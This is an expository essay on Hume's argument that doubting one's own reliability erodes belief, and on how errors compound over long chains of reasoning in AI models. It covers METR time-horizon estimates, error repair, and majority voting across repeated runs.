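Hume applied the argument even to the simplest sums. He reasoned that a long addition is a series of short ones, so if the total is uncertain, the short ones can't all be certain. The doubt about the equation doesn't depend on whether he was right about 2 + 2, because the person knows they have made mistakes before.

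The Regress Argument then turns to the figure of 95%:

1. A reasoner should correct every judgment of probability by judging how reliable its own judgment is.
2. That correction is also a judgment of probability, so it needs a correction too, and so on without end.
3. Each correction weakens the original belief, even if the verdict is favourable.
4. Nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions.
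5. So a reasoner that follows reason alone will end up with no beliefs.

In Millican's example, the first level is a person's solution, and the second is the estimate that they are right 95% of the time. The third is how well they estimate their reliability, and the fourth is how well they judge their skill at making such estimates.

Hume used "nothing" to mean having no opinion, not being sure that the answer is wrong. Millican suggests that Hume measured the strength of evidence as the number of favourable cases minus the number of unfavourable ones, divided by the total. On that scale, a record of 95 right and 5 wrong scores 0.90, and a record of 50 right and 50 wrong scores 0, so Hume's zero corresponds to a credence of 0.5.

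Hume didn't expect anyone's belief to fall to zero. He thought people can't stop judging any more than they can stop breathing, and that after the first or second correction the reasoning becomes too strained to affect what they believe. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. But he could find no error in the argument. Later readers found several, and Owen (2015), in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, quotes David Stove's verdict that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

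### Whether more doubt means less confidence

The third premise drew the earliest well-known objection. Thomas Reid (1785), in *Reasoning*, imagines checking a proof from Euclid several times and then asking how likely he is to have gone wrong. Deciding that a mistake is very unlikely should make him more confident of the proof, just as we believe a witness more after an inquiry finds nothing against the witness's character. The philosopher D. G. C. MacNabb made the same objection in 1951.

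We can test the premise with numbers. Suppose the person with the equation doesn't know whether they are right 90% or 99% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. Their credence in the solution should be the average:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.945

The fair price of insurance is then $55. Suppose the person begins to doubt the even odds. Their credence should be 0.936 if the odds should be 60 to 40 in favour of the lower figure, and 0.954 if they should be 60 to 40 in favour of the higher one. If the person has no reason to suspect one mistake more than the other, the average is 0.945 again. Further doubts about the odds can raise the figure as easily as lower it, but can never take it below 0.90 or above 0.99.

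A person who expects further reflection to lower their confidence already has a reason to lower it. Once they have done so, they no longer expect it to fall.

Being unsure of one's reliability also makes new evidence matter more. If the same person learns that they got a similar equation wrong, the odds that they are the 90% kind of reasoner rise from 1:1 to 10:1. Their credence in the new solution falls from 0.945 to about 0.908, and the fair price rises from $55 to $92. Someone who was certain of being right 94.5% of the time would not change their credence.

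Hume's premise is more plausible when the record is perfect, because an estimate of 100% can be wrong in only one direction. Suppose someone has answered 20 out of 20 equations correctly. If they began by treating every value of their own reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, their credence in the next answer should be 21/22, or about 95%. After 200 right answers out of 200, it should be 201/202, or about 99.5%. This reduction from 100% accounts for possible error in the estimate, and it happens only once because the calculation already averages over every reliability the person might have.

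Some of Hume's defenders, including Owen and Jonathan Bennett, propose that repeated doubt widens the margin of error until the estimate is useless. Millican replies that nobody has worked this out rigorously, and that it doesn't fit Hume's theory, in which a belief has a definite strength. A wider margin also doesn't necessarily change what the person should pay. Someone equally likely to be right 91% or 98% of the time should pay $55, and so should someone equally likely to be right 90% or 99% of the time, because the average is 94.5% in both cases.

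### Endless reductions that stop short of zero

Even if every new doubt did reduce confidence, the fourth premise would be false. Reid pointed out that endlessly many quantities can have a finite sum, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. Suppose the first doubt takes away 5% of a person's confidence, the second takes 0.5% of what is left, the third 0.05%, and so on. Starting from certainty, the result is:

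0.95 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.99995 × … ≈ 0.945

The reductions in confidence never end, but the first accounts for nearly all of the total loss. In general, if successive doubts remove fractions e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on of the remaining confidence, each less than 1, the share of the original confidence left is the product of the factors (1 − eᵢ). This product stays above zero exactly when the fractions have a finite sum.

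To see why a finite sum is enough, we can start with two factors. Their product, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, is at least 1 − (a + b). Repeating this step shows that the product of any number of factors is at least 1 minus the sum of their fractions. In the example, the fractions add up to about 0.056, so the product is at least 0.944. If the sum is finite but larger than 1, we can set aside enough of the early factors that the remaining fractions add up to less than 1. The product of the remaining factors is then above zero, and multiplying it by the early ones can't bring it to zero.

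An endless series of doubts can reduce confidence to zero even if each doubt is smaller than the last. If the first doubt removes ½ of the confidence, the second ⅓ of what is left, the third ¼ and so on, the remainder after n doubts is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. Confidence also approaches zero if each doubt removes 5% of what is left, with about 60% remaining after ten doubts and less than 1% after a hundred.

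Robert Fogelin replied on Hume's behalf that the chance of error may never fall below some fixed minimum. Millican finds this reasonable, because people are unlikely to be almost certain of their judgments about their judgments. So the mathematics shows that Hume's premise is false as a general rule, but human doubts still may not shrink fast enough to avoid his conclusion.

### Adding the cases where the doubt is justified

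Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, object that multiplying was the wrong calculation in the first place. Their example is someone who has added the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and got 500,500, which is correct. Let A be the claim that this is the sum, B the claim that A is probably true, C the claim that B is probably true, and so on. Multiplying P(A | B) by P(B) ignores the possibility that A is true even though B is false. The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to risk reports includes this possibility as a second term:

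P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose each claim in a series A, B, C and so on has a probability of 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.5 if it is false. Someone who is sure of B gives A a probability of 0.9. If they doubt B but are sure of C, then B has a probability of 0.9, and A has 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. If they doubt C as well but are sure of the next claim, A falls to 0.844. The reductions are 0.04, then 0.016, then 0.0064, each 0.4 times the previous one, so the probability of A approaches 5/6, or about 0.833.

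With other figures, repeated doubt raises the probability of A. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.8 if the next is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the person gives the last claim in the chain a probability of 0.5. The probability of A then rises from 0.55 to 0.575 and approaches 0.6 as the chain gets longer. In both examples, the effect of each additional doubt shrinks toward zero, but the probability of A does not. Peijnenburg and Atkinson suspect that Hume confused the shrinking effect of each doubt with a shrinking probability.

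Their formula doesn't refute Hume in every case, however, because losing all belief, as he expected, would mean ending at a probability of 0.5, not zero. If a yes-or-no message passes through 50 people, each of whom repeats it correctly 95% of the time and reverses it otherwise, the probability that it is still right at the end is 0.503, and anyone who hears it should have almost no opinion. Millican suggests that Hume may have had chains of testimony like this in mind.

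The message becomes worthless because one person's mistake reverses it. A mistake about one's own reliability does much less harm. If the person with the equation wrongly thinks they are 95% reliable, they may still be 90% reliable. The table compares the two cases using multiplication. In the last column, each claim has a probability of 0.95 if the next claim is true and 0.90 if it is false.

| Levels | Multiplying by 0.95 each time | Message passed along a line | Doubt about one's reliability |
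|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.947 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.503 | 0.947 |

Lolordo (2000), in *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, thinks that calculations like these misread Hume. On her account, he saw reasoning as a chain of ideas that produces a weaker belief as it grows longer. For example, someone who sees dark clouds expects rain. If they then consider that such expectations have usually been right, they add a link to the chain, which weakens the belief even though the thought is reassuring. Reid's objection would then be irrelevant.

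This is a poor guide to what people should believe, though it may well be what Hume meant. A longer chain deserves less trust if the conclusion depends on every link. The expectation of rain doesn't depend on the extra thought in this way, because the clouds would still be evidence of rain if that thought were mistaken.

### Whether reason requires another level

The argument for repeating the doubt is that any stopping point looks arbitrary. Fred Wilson argued in *Hume's Sceptical Argument Against Reason* that when we adjust our confidence for possible error, we draw another inference, which needs the same adjustment. William Morris called it "sheer dogmatism" to stop after one assessment without showing that such assessments are infallible. Both arguments assume that people should take into account everything they know, including about their own mistakes.

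Millican accepts that idea but denies that it leads to a regress. Someone who doubts their answer to the equation should substitute 16 back in or sketch the curve, which they can do without thinking about their own reliability. The offer of insurance gives them a reason to consider their reliability, and their marked schoolwork lets them estimate it. If they then doubt the 95% figure, they should recount. If the recount gives 97%, the fair price of the insurance drops to $30, but they have only counted the same answers more carefully and have not moved up to a third level.

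A real third level of doubt requires a different kind of record, one that shows how accurate the person's reliability estimates have been. Suppose the person has estimated their reliability on many kinds of problem, and later marking showed that every estimate was three percentage points too high. They should now lower their estimate from 95% to 92% and be willing to pay $80. They should still answer 16, because it is more than ten times as likely as all other answers combined.

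For a fourth level, the person would need a record of how well such corrections had worked. Millican doubts that anyone could describe a realistic case. The amount of data alone is a serious obstacle. If it takes 100 marked problems to estimate reliability once, and 100 such estimates to measure the bias in them, the third level needs 10,000 marked problems. The fourth level would need a million to test 100 corrections of that kind.

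Without such a record, a fourth-level doubt is speculation and gives the person nothing to take into account. Stopping there is not dogmatic, because a lack of information is not an arbitrary reason to stop. People also tend to reason worse about abstract questions than concrete ones, and worrying about one's ability can impair it. Millican gives the example of a chess player who loses an endgame by brooding on past failures.

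His last objection is that endless doubt does badly by Hume's own standard, which is to judge reasoning by its record. Someone who is right 95% of the time but lowers their confidence from 95% to 50% worsens their average Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.25.

In his lecture notes *Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason*, Millican (2025) adds that credence in a solution should depend on how reliable one is at mathematics, not on how well one judges that reliability. This is slightly too strong, since his own example of estimates that were three points too high shows that how well one judges it can matter when there is a record of those judgments.

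Morris and Henry Allison defend Hume differently, reading the argument as showing that a creature governed by reason alone would lose all its beliefs. People do have beliefs, so something besides reason must produce them. Millican answers that this works only if reason requires the regress. Otherwise, a purely rational creature could stop at 95% and keep its beliefs.

### What another level is worth

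Even when the information exists, it may not be worth collecting. Suppose the insurance costs $60. At 95% reliability the expected loss is $50, so the person should decline the policy. At 92% the expected loss is $80, so buying the policy saves $20 on average. If a third-level check has a one in four chance of showing that the true figure is 92%, and otherwise confirms the 95%, the person should pay at most $5 for it.

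Suppose the check does lower the figure to 92%, and a fourth-level check might move it to 91% or 93%. The expected loss would then be $90 or $70, so the person should buy the $60 policy either way. The fourth check is therefore worth nothing to them, even if it is perfectly accurate. It would be worth something if the policy cost $75, because they should then decline the policy if the figure rose to 93%.

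One person with one equation will rarely have a reason to go beyond the second level. An operator who has to make the same choice about 10,000 of a program's answers has more reason to, because a third-level check worth $5 per answer is worth $50,000 in total. The operator may already have the thousands of marked answers that the check requires, but those marks have to come from a source other than the program's own method. Millican points out that a program gains no information from an added level if it assesses its checks using the same mathematics as before. The same problem arises when models verify other models' verdicts.

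## How errors build up along a chain of steps

Hume treated a long addition as a series of short ones, any of which might go wrong. The same idea gives a first estimate for the 100-step problem, where a reasoner that gets each step right with probability 0.995 has to decide how much a ticket that pays $100 if its answer is right is worth.

### Multiplying the step accuracies

Suppose the steps are independent, the reasoner gets each one right with probability p, and it never repairs a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability pⁿ. For the 100-step problem this is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the ticket is worth about $61.

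We can also ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to some level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Longest chain with a 50% chance of success | With a 90% chance | With a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 10 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

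A reasoner with a step accuracy of 0.995 can take only two steps if the whole chain has to be right 99% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it take about ten times as many. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* concludes from this that gains in accuracy too small to notice on a test of single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

The formula is better known from a March 2023 debate at New York University, where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it to argue that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right only 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never right.

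An error rate of 1% per step turned out to be a large overestimate. In one test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models had to look up a list of numbers and add them in a single reply. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 2,176 of these steps with at least 80% accuracy. If its accuracy per step was constant, it made at most about one error in 10,000 steps.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds that most of the risk of error comes from a minority of tokens. It cites a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 matter and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the text is right about 40% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues also suspect that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Their account is still a hypothesis, because it combines separate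 studies and nobody has measured all of its quantities on the same tasks.

### Accuracy that changes along the way

The main experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether step accuracy stays constant. The researchers gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any errors were in execution.

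All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. If its accuracy were constant, that would require an error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than its first turn suggested. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Having to do both while keeping track of the total caused the errors.

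Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the record of earlier turns contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, although models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly declined. Planting more errors in the record lowered accuracy further, including for the largest models. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations, since a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with more wrong totals. Showing a model only its most recent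 turns reduced the effect.

When allowed to think before answering, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a record containing only errors as after one with no errors. Training may have taught them to produce correct answers instead of likely text. The software also removed their earlier thinking from the record, and their new thinking did not refer to previous answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit.

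When a single mistake ruins a task, self-conditioning can't change the chance of success, because it only affects the steps after the first mistake. The figure of 0.61 for the 100-step problem uses the accuracy of a reasoner that has made no mistakes yet. A decline in accuracy caused by length would lower that figure, for example to 0.37 if accuracy fell evenly from 0.995 at the first step to 0.985 at the last.

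Self-conditioning can, however, lead an operator who measures step accuracy to badly underestimate a model's chance of success. Suppose a model is 99.5% accurate until its first mistake and 90% accurate from then on. On average it makes about 2.5 mistakes per 100 steps, most of them after the first. An operator who counts them all will estimate its step accuracy at 97.5% and predict success on 8% of 100-step problems, when the true figure is 61%. The operator should count steps and mistakes only up to the first mistake in each run, which requires someone to find that mistake in a long record.

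Getting earlier steps right can also make a later step more accurate, even in a reasoning model. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 work through a puzzle several moves at a time from different starting positions. It got its hardest move right in 50% of attempts when it started at that move, in 74% when it started one move earlier, and in every attempt when it started two moves earlier.

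### Repairing mistakes

A reasoner that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. Suppose that at each step a right running result becomes wrong with probability 0.005, and a wrong one becomes right again with probability 0.05. If Rₙ is the probability that the result is right after n steps, then:

Rₙ₊₁ = 0.995 × Rₙ + 0.05 × (1 − Rₙ)

This probability stops changing when mistakes and repairs balance, that is, when 0.005 × R = 0.05 × (1 − R), so R is 10/11, or about 0.909. The distance from that level shrinks by a factor of 0.945 at every step. Since the reasoner starts out right, the probability after 100 steps is:

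R₁₀₀ = 0.909 + 0.091 × 0.945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

Suppose a reasoner has a 0.005 chance of making a mistake at each step and, once its result is wrong, a 0.05 chance per step of repairing it. Over 100 steps, it makes at least one mistake in 39% of runs but ends with a wrong result in only 9%. After 1,000 steps, its result is still right 91% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a reasoner that never repairs anything. Even a repair rate of 0.01 would raise the share of right results after 100 steps from 61% to 74%. But a reasoner that keeps revisiting its work may also spoil results that were right. If this doubled its error rate to 0.01, a reasoner with a repair rate of 0.05 would be right 83% of the time instead of 91%.

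It is optimistic to assume that every mistake is equally easy to repair. Suppose the reasoner never notices one mistake in five and repairs the rest at the same rate as before. It is then right 84% of the time after 100 steps and only 37% after 1,000. Repairable mistakes cause about half of the failures in the shorter chain, but nearly all the failures in the longer one come from mistakes the reasoner never notices.

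Pushkin and Abbé studied what happens when repair is impossible. In their main puzzle, Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces sit in a row on opposite sides of one empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colours. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for n = 13. The models received the strategy in the prompt, so again they only had to carry it out.

In one method, the researchers asked for each move in a separate call and showed the model only the current position. This protects the model from its earlier errors and usually worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. But it also leaves the model no way to notice a mistake, and each wrong position becomes the starting point for the next call. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle this way only up to n = 11.

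From n = 12 on, o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but failed more than half the time on a few of them. It typically dropped one piece from a long row of the same colour when writing out the new position. Taking the most common of several answers doesn't help if that answer is wrong. On the Towers of Hanoi, errors were rare at every move, which helps to explain how another team completed more than a million moves in one run.

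The *LEAD* method restores some of the model's context. When repeated attempts at a move disagree, the model works out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one, and the program pools what these attempts imply for the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with n = 13 in 76% of runs, but it solved none when the program used only attempts from the current position. Each solution used about 7 million tokens, roughly fifteen times as many as the method with isolated moves.

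### The same average with different results

When some steps are harder than others, the average step accuracy doesn't determine the chance of success. Three systems can all have an average of 0.995 on 100-step problems:

| Where the errors fall | Chance of a fully correct chain |
|---|---|
| One step in every problem has accuracy 0.5, and the other 99 never fail | 50% |
| Every step in every problem has accuracy 0.995 | 61% |
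| In one problem out of ten every step has accuracy 0.95, and the other nine problems have no errors | 90% |

Success is less likely when the errors are concentrated on one step of every problem, but more likely on average when they are concentrated in a few problems, because many errors in the same problem still cause only one failure. The system with the 90% record should still not be 90% confident of every answer, because it fails on more than 99% of the hard problems.

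Real systems show a similar pattern. The research organisation METR measures how well AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) complete software tasks of different lengths. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but its rate on most individual tasks was either 0% or 100%.

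### From steps to hours

Few real tasks come divided into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the agent to have a 50% chance of success.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's data. If a task is a long series of small subtasks, and the agent fails each minute's worth of them with the same probability, its success rate declines exponentially, like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

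P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

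People didn't fit the model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A 12-hour task is eight times as long, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25% because he halved the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the gap is larger than he thought.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

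In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard rate. Ord's model keeps it constant. The Weibull distribution has an extra number, the shape k, that lets it change:

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ T)ᵏ)

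If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. The value for people was about 0.37.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. When a more flexible curve was fitted, its shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. He put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

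Jacob Hilton had suggested a different mechanism in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and perhaps only the hardest matters. In his model, the task gets t random numbers, one for each unit of its length, and the agent gets T, a fixed amount. The agent succeeds if the highest number is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of the total, T ÷ (T + t).

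| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull with shape 0.6 | Hardest subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull curve predicts more success on long tasks than Ord's original model does, and less on short ones. Ord replied to Hilton that an agent more plausibly has to pass all the subtasks in sequence, with a chance of success that can vary between them. If the chances are equal, the hazard is constant. If one is much lower than the rest, the result depends mainly on that subtask.

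A falling hazard rate does not show that an agent gets more careful as it works. METR's data record whether the agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so the curve compares long tasks with short ones. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate by itself. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half of its tasks and a 0.1% chance in the other half. Its average failure rate at the first step is 0.55%. By step 300, most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining runs is only 0.16%, even though the rate for each task hasn't changed.

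The curve shouldn't do much to reassure a reasoner at step 300. Having made no mistakes so far would mean that its problem was probably easy, but a wrong step usually looks like a right one, so the reasoner only knows that it hasn't noticed any mistakes.

Long tasks may also go wrong in different ways from short ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs in which agents worked with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks got longer, planning and memory errors, such as forgetting a restriction in the original instructions, became dominant. Per-step accuracy measured on short tasks would leave out most of these errors.

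### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

Many uses of AI need a success rate well above 50%. If an agent completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time, the constant-hazard model gives about 10 minutes as the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, and Hilton's model gives about 7 minutes. The Weibull curve gives 37 seconds with a shape parameter of 0.6 but more than 6 minutes with 0.9, and Hamilton's estimates of that parameter for the best models cover the whole range.

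The data aren't yet sufficient to show which of these answers is right. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, similar to Hilton's but with an adjustable slope. Hamilton found the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. The two curves nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is. At a 99% success rate, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the true 99% horizon as unknown.

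Measuring a 99% success rate directly would take a large number of very short tasks. An agent would have to complete 299 of them without a failure before we could reject, at the usual 5% level, a success rate below 99%. Almost none of the tasks could be broken, since one broken task in a hundred would make a flawless agent look 99% reliable. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

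Using results from longer tasks to fill the gap has its own problems. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. An agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore get a *shorter* 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, whereas METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The usual fit also treats repeated runs of one task as independent. They call this assumption "certainly wrong", but add that it doesn't necessarily make the curve wrong.

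Even the 50% horizons of recent models are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in them would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but would barely affect how fast horizons are growing.

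METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The new measurements include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent's time horizon on programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far it can get in work whose steps can't be checked automatically.

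### Combining confidence in single steps

A reasoner that has a credence for each step can try to calculate its credence in the whole chain using one of two simple rules. It can multiply the credences, or take the lowest one, on the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link.

Multiplying the credences for each step gives the exact probability that all the steps are right, even if the steps aren't independent, provided each credence is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. But people and models often assign a credence to each step by itself. With 100 such credences of 0.995, the probability that all the steps are right could be anything from 0.5 to 0.995. It is 0.5 if no two mistakes ever occur in the same run, since the 100 chances of 0.005 then add up to 0.5, and 0.995 if the mistakes always occur together. The probability that the whole chain is right therefore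 can't be higher than the probability that its weakest step is right.

| Chain | Product | Weakest step | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent steps at 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| 99 independent steps at 0.9999 and one at 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 steps at 0.9 that all depend on reading the same symbol correctly | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 steps at 0.995, with a repair rate of 0.05 per step | 0.61 | 0.995 | 0.91 |

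(These figures ignore the chance that a flawed chain reaches the right answer by luck, which for a yes-or-no question would raise 0.61 to about 0.80.)

The reliability of the weakest step is a good estimate of the whole chain's reliability when one step carries most of the risk, as in Checkers Jumping, or when all the steps share one possible cause of failure. The estimate is far too high for a long chain of small risks, because a chain of 1,000 steps, each with a 0.995 chance of being correct, would get the same credence as a single step. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives too low an estimate if the steps share a cause of failure and the reasoner has counted it separately each time, or if the reasoner repairs its mistakes along the way.

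The product also depends on how the reasoner divides up its work. If it writes the same argument in 200 smaller steps, its credence in each should rise to about 0.9975, which leaves the product at 0.61. A model that reports 0.995 for every step that looks correct would get 0.37 instead, and would seem less reliable only because it showed more of its working.

An operator can test the product of the step accuracies against a record of marked answers. Suppose the product predicts that 61% of a system's 100-step answers are right. If 90% are right, the system is probably repairing its mistakes, or many of them have a common cause. If only 40% are right, the system's confidence in single steps may be too high. That error is hard to see in any one step, since a step accuracy of 0.991 instead of 0.995 would be enough to explain the gap.

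## What agreement between repeated runs shows

An operator who has no answer key can still run the same problem again. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein mentions a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that its report is true. The extra copies might expose a misprint in one copy, but they all repeat any mistake the reporter made.

Agreement between two runs is evidence that their answer is right if a mistake in the first run would probably have led to a different answer in the second. Suppose a reasoner is right on 80% of problems, its mistakes are random slips, and a second run has only a 2% chance of repeating a wrong answer from the first. The chance that both runs are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. If the two runs agree, credence in their answer should rise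 from 0.80 to 0.64 ÷ 0.644, or about 0.994. But if the mistakes come from misreading the question in a way that every run repeats, the second run will agree whether or not the first was right, and credence should stay at 0.80.

Language models can fall anywhere between these two cases. With the routines that made all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' outputs identical, a rerun adds no evidence, like another copy of the newspaper. When each run samples its tokens at random, a second run can avoid a slip that the first made, but it may still share a misunderstanding.

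### Counting votes

Self-consistency means sampling several answers from the same model and returning the most common one. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) explains that the method rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns voters who choose between two options, one of them right. If the voters err independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

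Suppose each run answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8. A vote of three is right if all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose independent runs choose between two answers, and each run is right 80% of the time. The majority of nine runs is then right 98% of the time. If each run is right less than half the time, adding runs makes the majority less accurate. When each run is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three runs and only 27% with nine.

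The condition has to hold on each question, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. With enough votes, a model that has an 80% chance of being right on every question will get almost everything right, but voting doesn't help a model that is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest.

Voting across repeated runs can help a real model on some questions and hurt it on others. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small open models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for the first model and 66% for the second. If a model chooses the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time, more votes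 make the wrong option more likely to win. The averages still rose because some questions gained as much as 70 percentage points, while the largest loss was 47.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common without being a majority, provided the wrong answers differ enough from each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them right. If we draw nine at random and take the most common answer, breaking ties at random, we get the right answer 20.5% of the time when all 12 wrong answers are the same and 97.8% when they all differ. We can't tell which of these figures applies from a log that records only which answers were right.

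On the 100-step problem, one run is right 61% of the time. A vote over nine independent runs would be right about 75% of the time if all the wrong runs gave the same number, and 99.7% if they all gave different numbers. Slips at different steps usually lead to different numbers, so the higher figure is more realistic if slips are the only kind of mistake.

### Voting on every step

Voting on final answers fails when chains are very long, because hardly any run reaches the right answer. An operator can instead take a vote among the runs at each step and pass only the winning result to the next step. If three runs attempt every step with an accuracy of 0.995, at least two must err for the vote to go wrong. Even if their wrong results always match, the probability of a wrong vote is about 0.000075 per step. The chance of getting every step right is then 99.3% over 100 steps and 93% over 1,000.

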